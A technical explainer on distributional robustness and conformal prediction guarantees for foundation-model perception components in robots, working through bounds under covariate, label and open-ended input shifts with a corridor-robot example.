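# Distributional robustness guarantees for foundation-model components whose inputs can change without limit

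## The component, the guarantee and the change in inputs

A distributional robustness guarantee is an upper limit on the error rate of machine-learning software that holds as long as the inputs it meets in use stay within a stated distance, the radius, of the data on which engineers measured it. Statisticians developed these guarantees for predictors with one fixed task and a known source of data. Robotics engineers now want them for foundation-model components, which are detectors, planners and robot policies that run on a large vision or language model pretrained on broad data. Such a component may face almost any scene and instruction, so it is far from obvious that anyone can defend a radius for it.

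### Why the rest of the machine needs a contract

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes the working loop of a vision-based machine with four equations. The machine has a true state s, such as its position relative to an obstacle. A sensor turns that state and everything else about the surroundings (light, dirt, weather) into an observation, such as a camera image. The perception component estimates the state from the image. A control policy, often with a planner in front of it, uses the estimate to pick an action, and the machine's dynamics determine the next state. Because the controller has no access to s itself, a perception error directly affects the machine's motion, which in turn determines the next image.

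A robot moves through buildings. Before each stretch of floor, its software sends a camera image and the question "Is the path clear?" to a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and returns text. If the answer is yes, the planner keeps the robot moving. Otherwise the robot stops, which is its fallback, the safe behaviour it switches to when it cannot rely on the component. Before deployment, the engineers tested the model on a calibration set of 1,000 images with known answers, and it was wrong on 50 of them, or 5%.

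Engineers have good tools for analysing the planner, the brakes and the wheels, but poor ones for analysing the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore separates the controller and dynamics from the sensor and perception. Its method uses triples of an assumption, a component and a property, each stating that the component has the property if the assumption holds for the component's surroundings. For the robot, the assumption might be that at most 5% of the network's answers are wrong, and the property that the collision rate stays below some limit. Engineers can then prove the property for the planner and brakes without analysing the network, but someone still has to show that the network meets the 5% limit.

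Nobody can write down what a neural network should output for every possible image. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives this lack of specifications as the main obstacle to safety analysis and uses a perception contract instead. This is a deliberately loose description that contains the network's actual behaviour over part of the environment but is tight enough to prove the whole control loop safe. Earlier work built such contracts for lane keeping and automated landing. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned a contract from data for a quadcopter's vision system. It gives a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller that used this set landed the quadcopter safely, while the baseline controller without it failed.

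The rest of the pipeline therefore needs a guarantee of the form "if the inputs meet this condition, the error rate is at most this value", and the condition matters as much as the bound. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* checks empirically, on collected input-output data, that the network obeys its contract. Peper and colleagues point out that a new environment can break the assumptions behind a finished safety proof. They respond by stating both their confidence that the new environment falls within the verified model and the probability that the system is then safe. Computing that confidence requires runs from the new environment with known true states. Such data, which pair inputs from the deployment conditions with their correct answers, are called target labels, and an engineer preparing for an unknown building has none.

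### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the standard way to obtain the "at most that" half with almost no assumptions about the model. It returns a set of answers instead of a single one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the split version, which keeps the calibration data apart from the data used to fit the model:

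1. Choose a score s(x, y), a number that is large when answer y fits input x badly. For a classifier, the negative of the probability that the model gives to y will do.
2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Choose an allowed error α, sort the n scores from small to large, and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold q.
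4. For a new input x, return every answer y whose score is at most q. This is the prediction set.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true answer. The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee holds because, under exchangeability, the new example's score is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 scores, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. This is true even if the model is bad or the sample is small, though a bad model produces large prediction sets.

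With the robot's 1,000 images and α = 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score. The model was right on 950 images, so the 951st score is the lowest among its 50 mistakes, and almost every new image gets a set with one answer. If the engineers want 99% coverage, the threshold rises to the 991st score, which belongs to the 41st of the 50 mistakes, where the model may have given the true answer a probability of only 8%. The set then contains both "clear" and "blocked" whenever the less likely answer has a probability of at least 8%, so the robot stops more often.

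Even before the inputs change, the guarantee has a weakness, because coverage is an average over all inputs. If 900 of the calibration images show clear paths and 100 show blocked ones, all 50 mistakes may fall on the blocked paths. The model would then miss half of all obstacles while its overall error rate stayed at 5%. Class-conditional coverage, which engineers measure separately for each true answer, would be about 50% for "blocked".

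### Kinds of shift

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the conformal guarantee as "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free". It holds for any distribution, as long as the calibration and deployment data share it. They rarely do, even when people try hard to match them. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, cite a team that rebuilt the test sets of two standard image benchmarks using the original procedures and found accuracies 3 to 15% lower than published on CIFAR-10 and more than 11% lower on ImageNet.

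In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to any given input stays the same. Suppose the robot's model errs on 2% of brightly lit images and 32% of dim ones, and a tenth of the calibration images are dim. Its error rate on the calibration set is then 5%, but on an evening shift with 60% dim images it rises to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal prediction regains its coverage if engineers weight each calibration example by the ratio of its input's frequency in deployment to its frequency in calibration, which they have to know. Here each dim image would get a weight of 6 and each bright one a weight of 4/9.

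A label shift changes how often each answer is correct, but the images belonging to each answer look the same as before. If the model that misses half of all obstacles is moved from offices, where one path in ten is blocked, to a building site where half are, its error rate rises from 5% to 25%. Reweighting works here too, with each answer weighted by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one.

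Joint shift is the general case, in which inputs and answers can change together in any way. It includes changes in the rule itself, which Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, call concept shift. For example, if a building manager decides that plastic strip curtains now count as clear, the right answer to an old image changes. The weighting theorem extends to joint shifts in theory, but according to Angelopoulos and colleagues, people can in practice estimate the ratios mainly for covariate and label shifts. A method that protects against every joint shift of a given size also loses efficiency by covering shifts that may be implausible. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) proposes treating changes in the inputs separately from changes in the rule to reduce this loss.

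New inputs are harder to handle. These are deployment inputs of a kind that has zero probability under the calibration distribution, such as images of floodwater on the floor for a robot whose engineers drew images only from dry buildings. The ratio of new frequency to old has no finite value for these inputs, and the weighting theorems exclude them by assumption. Zhao gives a short proof that no procedure that learns from the calibration data alone can guarantee a low error if such inputs are common. Suppose two worlds agree on everything the calibration data could contain, but the correct answer to every floodwater image is "clear" in one and "blocked" in the other. Both worlds produce the same data, so the procedure gives the same answers in both, and on each floodwater image it is wrong in one of them.

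The proof leaves two possible ways to obtain a guarantee. Knowledge from another source, perhaps pretraining or physics, may settle the answers for new inputs, or someone may be able to limit how often new inputs appear. An input shift is open-ended when the second way seems unavailable because nobody can list or bound the kind and size of the change beforehand.

### The ambiguity set and its radius

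When the engineers cannot name the deployment distribution, they can try to protect against a family of candidates. They choose a measure of distance D between distributions and a number ρ. The ambiguity set of radius ρ contains every distribution Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ, where P is the calibration distribution. Cauchois and colleagues replace the ordinary conformal threshold with the largest threshold that any distribution in the set would require. With the distances they use, a shift of at most ρ in images and answers can shift the scores by at most ρ, so the calculation only has to consider distributions of scores, which are single numbers, instead of distributions over all possible images. Coverage then holds, up to a small correction for sample size, as long as the true shift is, in their words, "no more than our guess".

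The distance determines which changes the set can contain. Cauchois and colleagues use distances built from probability ratios, which exclude new inputs. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much probability has to move and how far, which allows new inputs. In the simplest version of this distance, the radius is the share of deployment cases that may differ from calibration in any way. A radius of 3% raises the robot's worst-case error from 5% to 8%. To guarantee 95% coverage, the engineers must raise the threshold from the 95th to the 98th percentile of the calibration scores. At a radius of 5%, no finite threshold guarantees this coverage, and every prediction set contains both answers.

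### What is different about foundation-model components

The mathematics so far does not depend on the kind of model. Foundation models differ from other models in how much anyone knows about P, the task, and where the component will be used.

Developers seldom disclose the pretraining data. Zhao notes that a broad mixture makes many deployment conditions less unusual for the model, but that outsiders can hardly tell which conditions it covers. An input's distance from the calibration set is therefore a doubtful guide to how difficult it is for the model. Floodwater may look very different from the robot's 1,000 images but be familiar from pretraining. A model may also do well on test images because its pretraining data included very similar ones, and the 5% would then make it look more reliable than it is. Yang and colleagues add that even very large models remain limited by their training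 data and can be confidently wrong outside it.

An ordinary detector uses labels fixed in training, but a vision-language model gets its labels, or its whole task, from text at run time. "Is the path clear?" and "is the path clear for a wheelchair?" are different tasks with different right answers and scores, so a threshold calibrated on the first has no guarantee on the second. When users write free-form instructions, engineers cannot calibrate every wording in advance. Zhao treats a language model's test distribution as a product of prompts, formats and scoring rules, any of which can differ in deployment. It is unclear what a distance of 0.03 between two populations of instructions would mean to the person who must approve it.

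*A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes robots moving from factories, where operators control risk by keeping people out, to homes, restaurants and public squares. It finds foundation models at two levels of a robot. Language and vision-language models do the high-level planning, while vision-language-action policies turn images and instructions directly into motion commands. These policies merge perception, planning and control into one network. They may produce no intermediate estimate for a perception contract to cover, so a guarantee has to concern the actions themselves.

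Conformal prediction also needs a score, and the natural one is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Yang and colleagues observe that companies selling access to a model over the internet often withhold these probabilities. Other measures of uncertainty require asking the model the same question many times, and some multiply the computation per answer by a factor of 2 to 20 or more. The extra time matters for a robot that has to decide before it reaches the next stretch of floor.

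### Three tests for a guarantee

A guarantee for a component like the robot's is meaningful if it passes three tests.

1. It is valid: the conditions of the theorem hold in the deployment, and the promised error rate follows from them.
2. It is not vacuous. A prediction set that always contains both "clear" and "blocked" has perfect coverage and tells the planner nothing.
3. Someone can say why the radius is large enough, with a reason that concerns the deployment and would survive if the resulting number were inconvenient.

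A larger radius makes a guarantee more likely to hold but less informative. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyzes this trade-off for robust decisions. If the radius is smaller than the true shift, the decision remains vulnerable to the shift. Once the radius exceeds the true shift, the direct harm from the shift vanishes, but if the radius keeps growing, the loss from excessive caution becomes the main problem.

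No theorem gives the reason required by the last test, because every theorem assumes the radius. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) is a typical case. Its monitors predict, while a system is running, whether it will meet its specification, and the guarantee assumes that the distribution of whole trajectories has shifted by at most a given radius ε. The mathematics is sound under that assumption, but whoever installs the monitor has to find ε.

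### Design setting or unsupported assumption

People who favour the radius treat it as a design setting, much like a safety factor in construction. Ordinary conformal prediction amounts to a radius of zero, which is almost certainly wrong, and any sensible positive radius looks better. When Cauchois and colleagues tilted the test inputs of nine regression datasets along the direction in which they already varied most, even small tilts frequently pushed coverage below the guaranteed 95%. There are also established ways to choose the radius. *Distributionally robust trading strategies for renewable energy producers* (2022) suggests using cross-validation or the trader's appetite for risk. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) translates the radius into an equivalent protection against rare bad outcomes, which a decision-maker can judge. A conditional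 statement can also be useful when nobody is sure the condition holds. An engineer who learns that the robot's worst-case error would rise from 5% to 8% if 3% of cases were arbitrary knows something about the design that the 5% figure alone doesn't show.

The opposing view is that these successes come from settings unlike the robot's. An energy trader faces the same market every day and can test a radius against past days. In the inventory problem of *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, planners already know that demand will rise, but not by how much. Even among advocates, Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of radius a longstanding problem and their own estimate of it heuristic, and *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* warns that a wrong distribution at the centre of the set can make the confidence in a radius meaningless.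 Learning the radius from data has had mixed results. In one experiment in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), the target was to contain the true distribution in 95% of 4,000 simulated tasks, which included regions absent from the training data and a deliberately misspecified model. By a numerical proxy, sets centred on a neural network's prediction from context succeeded in about 70% of tasks, and sets centred on the past data in about 89%. Those were small synthetic problems with a known truth. A robot that may meet its first flooded corridor next week has no past floods to learn from, so any radius chosen for it would be a guess, even if a theorem covers every shift within that radius. Much therefore depends on whether past deployments carry any information about the size of the next shift.

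## What the theorems promise once a radius is given

If the robot's engineers are given a radius they trust, what they can conclude from it depends on which distance it is measured in. Statisticians have proved guarantees for several families of distances, and the same change in the robot's surroundings can be infinitely large by one distance and small by another.

We can compare the theorems on a single case. A pipe bursts, and from then on one image in ten shows floodwater, which had zero probability under the calibration distribution. The other nine still come from that distribution, on which the model errs 5% of the time. At worst the model is wrong on every floodwater image, so its error rate is at most 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. This mixture bound doesn't require a distance between distributions, but the engineers have to know the share of new inputs and that nothing else has changed.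 A theorem with a radius is useful if it gives a similar bound when the engineers know less about the change.

### Distances built from probability ratios

Cauchois and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of f-divergences. For each image-answer pair, let r be the pair's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in calibration. The divergence is the average of f(r) over the calibration distribution, where f is convex and f(1) = 0, so identical distributions have zero divergence. Choosing f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and f(r) = ½(r − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence.

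Cauchois and colleagues find the threshold for a radius ρ by reducing the search to a problem about a single number:

1. Fix a threshold. For coverage it only matters on which side of the threshold a score falls. Let β be the share of scores at or below it in calibration and z the share in deployment.
2. The shift that lowers this share from β to z at the smallest divergence scales all cases below the threshold by z/β and all cases above it by (1 − z)/(1 − β). Its divergence is βf(z/β) + (1 − β)f((1 − z)/(1 − β)).
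3. The smallest z that keeps this divergence within ρ is the worst-case coverage of the threshold, g(β).
4. Find the β at which g(β) equals the coverage the engineers want, and use the calibration score at that level as the threshold.

The new level depends only on f, ρ and the desired coverage. For the chi-square divergence, g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)), or zero if this is negative.

Suppose a mild shift raises the share of dim images from 10% to 20%. The ratio r is then 2 for dim images and 8/9 for bright ones, so the divergence is about 0.056. The same formula works for the error rate, because "the model is right" is also an event with a calibration probability of 95%. At this radius, the formula gives a worst-case error of 12.3%, while the true error after the shift is 8%. To keep 95% coverage, the engineers have to raise the threshold from the 951st calibration score to the 988th.

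For the evening shift with 60% dim images, the divergence is 1.39 and the worst-case error is 41%, about twice the true 20%. The worst case is this high because the ambiguity set contains every joint shift of that size, including ones that concentrate on images the model already gets wrong. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* narrows the gap by reweighting for the change in inputs and using the radius only for changes in the rule. If the rule has not changed, the radius can be zero and the estimate falls to 20%. But the paper also notes that a change in the rule can't be identified from unlabelled inputs, so this smaller radius also has to come from outside the data.

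The guarantee also weakens gradually if the radius is too small. Suppose the engineers choose a radius for the mild shift, but the evening shift occurs. Substituting the true divergence into g shows that coverage is still at least 80%, instead of the 95% they wanted.

None of these guarantees covers the burst pipe. Cauchois and colleagues restrict their theory to functions f that eventually grow faster than any multiple of r, as those for the chi-square and Kullback-Leibler divergences do. If floodwater appears in 10% of deployment images and one in a thousand calibration images, the chi-square divergence is about 4.9. At one in a million it is about 5,000, and it grows without limit as the calibration frequency approaches zero. The Kullback-Leibler divergence rises much more slowly, from about 0.37 to 1.06 in the same two cases, but it too becomes infinite at zero. So no finite radius in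 either divergence includes a kind of input that had zero probability in calibration, however rare it is in deployment. The engineers also can't tell from 1,000 dry images whether floodwater had a probability of one in a million or zero, and the divergence is finite only in the first case.

### Total variation and Hellinger distance

Some distances, such as total variation, grow slowly enough with r to stay finite when new inputs appear. Total variation is the share of cases that differ from calibration in any way. For the burst pipe it is 0.1, and the worst-case error at that radius is 15%. This is half a percentage point above the mixture bound because the ambiguity set also contains shifts that replace only images the model got right.

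The Hellinger distance H compares the square roots of the two probability densities p and q: H² = ½∫(√p − √q)². It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no cases in common. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, prove that a model with calibration error e has, at any distribution within Hellinger radius ρ, an error of at most

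e + 2(1 − ρ²)√(s·e(1 − e)) + s(1 − 2e), where s = ρ²(2 − ρ²).

The theorem requires ρ² ≤ 1 − √e. For e = 5%, this allows radii up to about 0.88, where the bound reaches 100%. The loss must have a known maximum, but the theorem requires no smoothness or knowledge of the network's internals, so engineers can apply it to a model they access over the internet that returns only answers.

The proof turns probabilities into geometry:

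1. Replace each distribution by the square root of its density. Because a density integrates to 1, its square root is a vector of length 1 in a space of functions. The inner product of the calibration and deployment vectors is 1 − H², so a small Hellinger distance means a small angle between them.
2. Accuracy is also an inner product, between a distribution's vector and the same vector after multiplication by a function that is 1 where the model is right and 0 where it is wrong.
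3. Take the deployment vector, the calibration vector and the calibration vector after this multiplication, and write all their inner products into a 3 × 3 table, called a Gram matrix. The determinant of a Gram matrix is never negative, since it is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span.
4. The calibration error and the radius fix every entry except the inner product of the deployment vector with the multiplied one. The condition on the determinant is a quadratic inequality in this one unknown, which therefore has to lie between two roots.
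5. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality converts the lower root into a lower limit on accuracy in deployment, and hence an upper limit on error.

For right-or-wrong errors, the bound can be computed by adding two angles. An error rate of 5% corresponds to an angle of 12.9°, whose squared sine is 0.05. The burst pipe shifts the distribution by a Hellinger distance of √(1 − √0.9), or about 0.227, which corresponds to an angle of 18.4° between the two distributions. The angles sum to 31.4°, whose squared sine is about 0.27, so the bound is about 27%, nearly twice the mixture bound.

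| Hellinger radius | Share of new inputs that produces this distance | Mixture bound | Hellinger bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.227 | 10% | 14.5% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 21% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 47% | 66% |

The Hellinger bound is higher because its ambiguity set includes distributions that cause more errors than floodwater does. At radius 0.227, one such distribution has no new inputs, but the images the model already gets wrong become 5.4 times as common and make up 27% of cases. The mixture bound is appropriate when engineers know that the change consists of 10% new inputs, and the Hellinger bound when they know only the distance. At a radius of about 0.39, the Hellinger bound passes 50%, the error rate of guessing "clear" or "blocked" at random.

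The two bounds coincide for a model that makes no mistakes in calibration, which helps to explain why the certified error was close to the measured error in one experiment by Weber and colleagues. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits whose colour revealed the label, then mixed in a growing share of digits with the colours swapped. The classifier was perfect on the original digits and failed on the swapped ones. They also generated 100,000 random changes in the class frequencies of an image dataset and a text dataset, some of which introduced unseen classes. The bounds held, but with a clear gap between them and the measured error. The gap is also wide for the robot's move from offices to a building site, where the Hellinger distance is 0.32 and the bound is 40%, while the true error is 25%.

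The certificates scale to large networks. Weber and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous ones for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 object classes. The certificates also account for the limited sample on which engineers measure the error. With 1,000 images and 99% confidence, the general inequalities they use would raise the robot's bound at radius 0.227 from 27% to about 37%.

Total variation and Hellinger distance have a different weakness: they don't measure how much an image has changed. Suppose a new camera makes every image slightly darker, so that no deployment image could have come from the old camera. Both distances are then 1, their maximum, even if the model gives the same answers as before.

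### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far images move. It depends on a chosen distance between two single images, and it is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by pairing the cases of one distribution with those of the other. If the model's loss changes by at most L for every unit of the chosen distance, a shift of radius ρ raises the average loss by at most L × ρ. L is called a Lipschitz constant and measures how smooth the model is.

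Weber and colleagues note that computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly is intractable for a common type of network, and that certificates that depend on it quickly become vacuous as networks grow. In their comparison on small synthetic problems, two Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks became wider or deeper, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed. A right-or-wrong error has no finite L, because for some images an arbitrarily small change flips the answer.

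The choice of distance between images is arguably the deeper problem. Pixel distance, the obvious candidate, can rate a harmless change as larger than a dangerous one. Take an evenly grey corridor image of 224 × 224 pixels, with colour values of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the brightness, which leaves the right answer unchanged, moves the image by about 97 units of Euclidean distance. Adding a black cable three pixels thick across the whole corridor, which can trip the robot, moves it by only about 22. A radius large enough for dimmer light is therefore more than large enough for cables. A Wasserstein shift can then turn an image of a clear corridor into one with a cable while the recorded answer stays "clear", so any model that detects the cable is counted as wrong. Because the worst case over this ambiguity set includes such mislabelled images, we can infer little about real corridors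 from the bound.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) avoid both problems in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* for changes that a designer can write as a formula. A colour shift, for instance, has three parameters that scale the red, green and blue values by powers of two. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest parameter vector that turns one into the other, so doubling an image's red values moves it a distance of 1. The distance is infinite if no colour shift links the images or if their correct answers differ.

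The method adds randomness to the input instead of requiring a smooth network. Before the model receives an image, its colours are shifted by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two images a distance d apart then produce two overlapping distributions of recoloured images, and the share that does not overlap is at most erf(d/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. The model receives the same images in the overlapping part, so its accuracy can differ only on the rest. Because this function is concave, the bound still holds when d is replaced by its average over all pairs, so a Wasserstein shift of size ρ lowers accuracy by at most erf(ρ/(2√2σ)). If new lamps double the red values in a fifth of the robot's images, the average distance is 0.2, and with σ = 1 accuracy falls by at most 8 percentage points. This drop is measured from the accuracy of the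 randomised model, which must handle recoloured images even when nothing has shifted.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) with shifts in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. In one variant, the software keeps a single colour channel chosen at random. Colour shifts then make no difference, so the certified accuracy stays at 87.1% at any radius. Hue shifts have a similar guarantee, because a random rotation through the whole colour circle removes the information that a shift would change. A guarantee can therefore have an unlimited radius, provided the designers name the type of change beforehand and can make the model ignore it.

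Open-ended shift, by contrast, can make the Wasserstein distance infinite. No colour shift turns a dry floor into a flooded one, so under this distance even a small share of floodwater images is enough. Kumar and colleagues say that fixed formulas may not suit more sophisticated changes, and they leave weather, among other things, to future work.

### Lévy-Prokhorov distance

If the robot gets a darker camera the same week the pipe bursts, every image changes a little and some change completely. A Lévy-Prokhorov ambiguity set has one parameter for each kind of change. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that it contains exactly the distributions that result when every case moves by at most a distance ε and a fraction ρ of cases then moves anywhere. An adversary may choose which cases to displace. Setting ε = 0 gives the total variation distance, and setting ρ = 0 gives a version of the Wasserstein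 distance that limits the largest movement instead of the average one.

The worst-case coverage of a conformal threshold q is the share of calibration scores at or below q − ε, minus ρ. To restore coverage of 1 − δ, the engineers take the 1 − δ + ρ quantile of the calibration scores and add ε to it. Because ε is measured in score units, engineers who know only how far images move have to multiply that distance by a Lipschitz constant of the score, which brings back the difficulty with Wasserstein distances. The fraction ρ carries over from images to scores unchanged.

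A 90% guarantee fails when ρ is 10%, just as a 95% guarantee fails when ρ is 5%, because the level 1 − δ + ρ reaches 100%. The burst pipe is exactly at this limit. The displaced tenth could all have scores above any threshold the engineers choose, which would leave no allowance for ordinary mistakes.

With a limited number of calibration examples, the threshold becomes infinite even earlier. Ordinary conformal coverage is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn, so an unlucky set can leave them with less. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive a stronger version in which the coverage holds for the set actually drawn, with a chosen confidence 1 − β. With K calibration scores, the required level is

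1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)) + ρ.

The threshold is finite only if this is at most K/(K + 1). With 1,000 scores, a 90% guarantee and 90% confidence, the square root is 3.4 percentage points, so the threshold is finite only if ρ is at most about 6.5%. Their restatement of the average guarantee of Aolaritei and colleagues allows a ρ of up to about 9.7%.

The 6.5% limit is partly due to the loose inequality that produces the square root. Long and colleagues also give an exact binomial calculation for the case without shift, and using it in the same proof would raise the limit to about 9.8%. The limit would stay below 10% even with the best possible statistics and unlimited calibration examples.

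A finite threshold may also be of little use. With the 6.5% formula, when ρ is below about 1.5%, the robot's prediction sets contain at most one answer, because the threshold is still the score of an image the model got right. When ρ is 5.6%, the threshold is the 991st score, the same as for 99% coverage without a shift, and the robot stops more often. When ρ is above 6.5%, every set contains both answers. The additive correction ε can also make every set contain all the answers, because a score made from a probability has a maximum, and adding even a modest margin to a threshold near that maximum admits every answer.

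### Measuring the shift in scores

Defenders of the radius can reply that most of these difficulties come from measuring distances between images, when the guarantee only concerns scores. The shift in scores is never larger than the shift in images and answers, whether measured by total variation, Hellinger distance or the distances of Cauchois and colleagues. It can be much smaller, so two populations of images may be far apart but have similar distributions of scores.

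In the burst-pipe example, comparing scores instead of images can tighten the bound. Suppose pretraining has taught the model something about water, and it errs on 30% of floodwater images. The overall error is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. With the crudest possible score, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two score distributions is about 0.006, but the divergence between the image distributions is infinite. The Hellinger distance falls from 0.227 to about 0.037, and the Hellinger bound from 27% to 7.5%, which is the true error.

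Measuring shift in the scores is useful for a foundation-model component because scores are numbers on a common scale, even where distance between instructions has no clear meaning. It also takes account of what the model's pretraining covered, since inputs that never occurred in calibration count as a shift only to the extent that the model handles them differently.

The distance does not always stay finite, however. If the model is confidently wrong about floodwater, the true answers may get scores higher than any that the calibration distribution can produce. The Kullback-Leibler and chi-square divergences are then infinite for the scores as well. The total variation distance remains finite but is a poor guide to coverage, as Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*. It ignores where the two score distributions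 differ. If 3% of cases move from one low score to another, coverage is unchanged, but if they move above the threshold, it falls by 3 percentage points, even though the total variation distance can be the same in both cases.

Xu and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance W between the score distributions. They show that coverage differs from its intended level by at most √(2MW), where M is the maximum of the calibration scores' probability density. The square root makes this bound rather loose for small shifts. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then M = 1, and an average movement of 0.01 allows a coverage gap of up to 14 percentage points. A good classifier gives most true answers scores close to zero, which makes M larger and the bound looser.

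The engineers still need a value for W, or for whichever score distance they use. Xu and colleagues bound W by the sum of two terms. The first is the distance between the input distributions multiplied by a Lipschitz constant of the score. The second is the size of the change in the rule multiplied by a constant for how strongly the scores respond to it. This bound still depends on the image distance and the smoothness constant that the move to scores was supposed to remove. It also depends on the change in the rule, which unlabelled images can't reveal.

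The paper's own algorithm works because it makes a stronger assumption, that the deployment distribution is an unknown mixture of several training distributions. This excludes the burst pipe, because no mixture of data from dry buildings includes a flooded one. On six regression datasets, the algorithm reduced coverage gaps to 3.2% with prediction sets 37% smaller, on average, than those of a worst-case method.

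If the engineers know only that 10% of inputs are new, the distribution of the right-or-wrong score can shift by a Hellinger distance of at most 0.117. The bound at that radius is 14.5%, the same as the mixture bound. A lower bound requires knowing how the model performs on floodwater, and the 30% figure in the example above was an assumption.

The engineers cannot get this figure from the scores alone, because computing the score of the true answer requires knowing that answer. Zhao's argument about two worlds with opposite answers applies here too, even if the engineers have unlabelled floodwater images. If the model answers "clear" to all of them, the overall error is 4.5% in the world where the robot can cross the water and 14.5% in the world where it cannot, although the images and the model's outputs may be identical in both. The engineers need target labels or outside knowledge about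 the water to determine which score distance applies.

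## Whether data can tell us the radius

Statisticians use the word "radius" for two quantities, and more calibration data reduces only one. The first is sampling error, which arises because engineers measure on a limited number of examples. With 1,000 images, the robot's measured error of 5% will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate in the calibration buildings, and with 100,000 images, within about 0.14. The second is deployment shift, the distance between the calibration distribution and the one the robot meets later. When 60% of the images are dim, the model's error rate is 20%, however many calibration images the engineers collected.

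Much of the theory of ambiguity sets is about sampling error. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* observes that most existing bounds require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. A radius chosen this way protects against overfitting to a sample of only 1,000 images, but not against a shift of fixed size, such as the one caused by the burst pipe.

### How much data a distance needs

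Even the sampling-error radius can be too large to be useful. Suppose the robot's network represents each image by an embedding, a list of d = 512 numbers, and the engineers want a Wasserstein ball around their sample that contains the true calibration distribution. The true distribution may fill the space between the N sample points, so its distance from the sample is roughly the distance from a new image's embedding to the nearest sample point. To halve that distance, the engineers need 2^d times as many points, so the error shrinks like N^(−1/d).

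At d = 512, halving the error takes 2^512 (about 10^154) times as much data. The factor N^(−1/512) is 1 for a single image, 0.987 for 1,000 images and 0.973 for a million. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* has the dimension in the same place in the exponent of its concentration formula, and describes the resulting radius as safe but possibly pessimistic in high dimensions.

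There are several ways to reduce this cost:

- The embeddings may not use all 512 dimensions. If they lie close to a surface with 10 dimensions, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the data. That is still a lot, and floodwater may vary in directions in which dry corridors do not.
- The engineers can measure the distance between scores instead of embeddings. Scores are single numbers, for which the error shrinks like N^(−1/2), so four times the data halves it.
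- They can use known structure. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, obtain a rate that does not depend on the dimension when the data come from causal equations with independent noise terms. It is hard to imagine what those equations would be for the pixels of a corridor.
- They can give up on containing the whole distribution and bound only the loss of the decision they will take. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* obtains an N^(−1/2) rate for its sampling error this way.

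All four reduce only sampling error. The last paper's bounds still contain a separate term for the distance to the deployment distribution, and its methods for setting the radius require the size or direction of the shift as an input, which must come from outside the training data.

### Bounding the distance from above

To defend a radius, the engineers need an upper limit on the distance between the calibration distribution and the shifted distribution. Standard two-sample tests don't provide that limit. Suppose the engineers send the robot through a new building under manual control, collect 1,000 unlabelled images and compare them with the calibration images. A test can show that the two distributions differ, but if it finds no difference, the distributions may still be far apart.

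Without further assumptions, samples cannot give a useful upper bound on total variation distance. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) considers procedures that compute a 95% upper confidence bound from two samples and are valid for all distributions. It proves that if the distributions are continuous, any such procedure returns 1, the largest possible distance, at least 95% of the time. This holds for any sample size and in any dimension, even if the two distributions are identical.

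To see why, suppose each building can produce only a trillion particular images and the two buildings share none. The distance between their distributions is then 1. But 1,000 images from each would almost certainly contain no repeats, and they could look exactly like 2,000 draws from one continuous distribution. A procedure that is valid for all distributions must always allow for this possibility.

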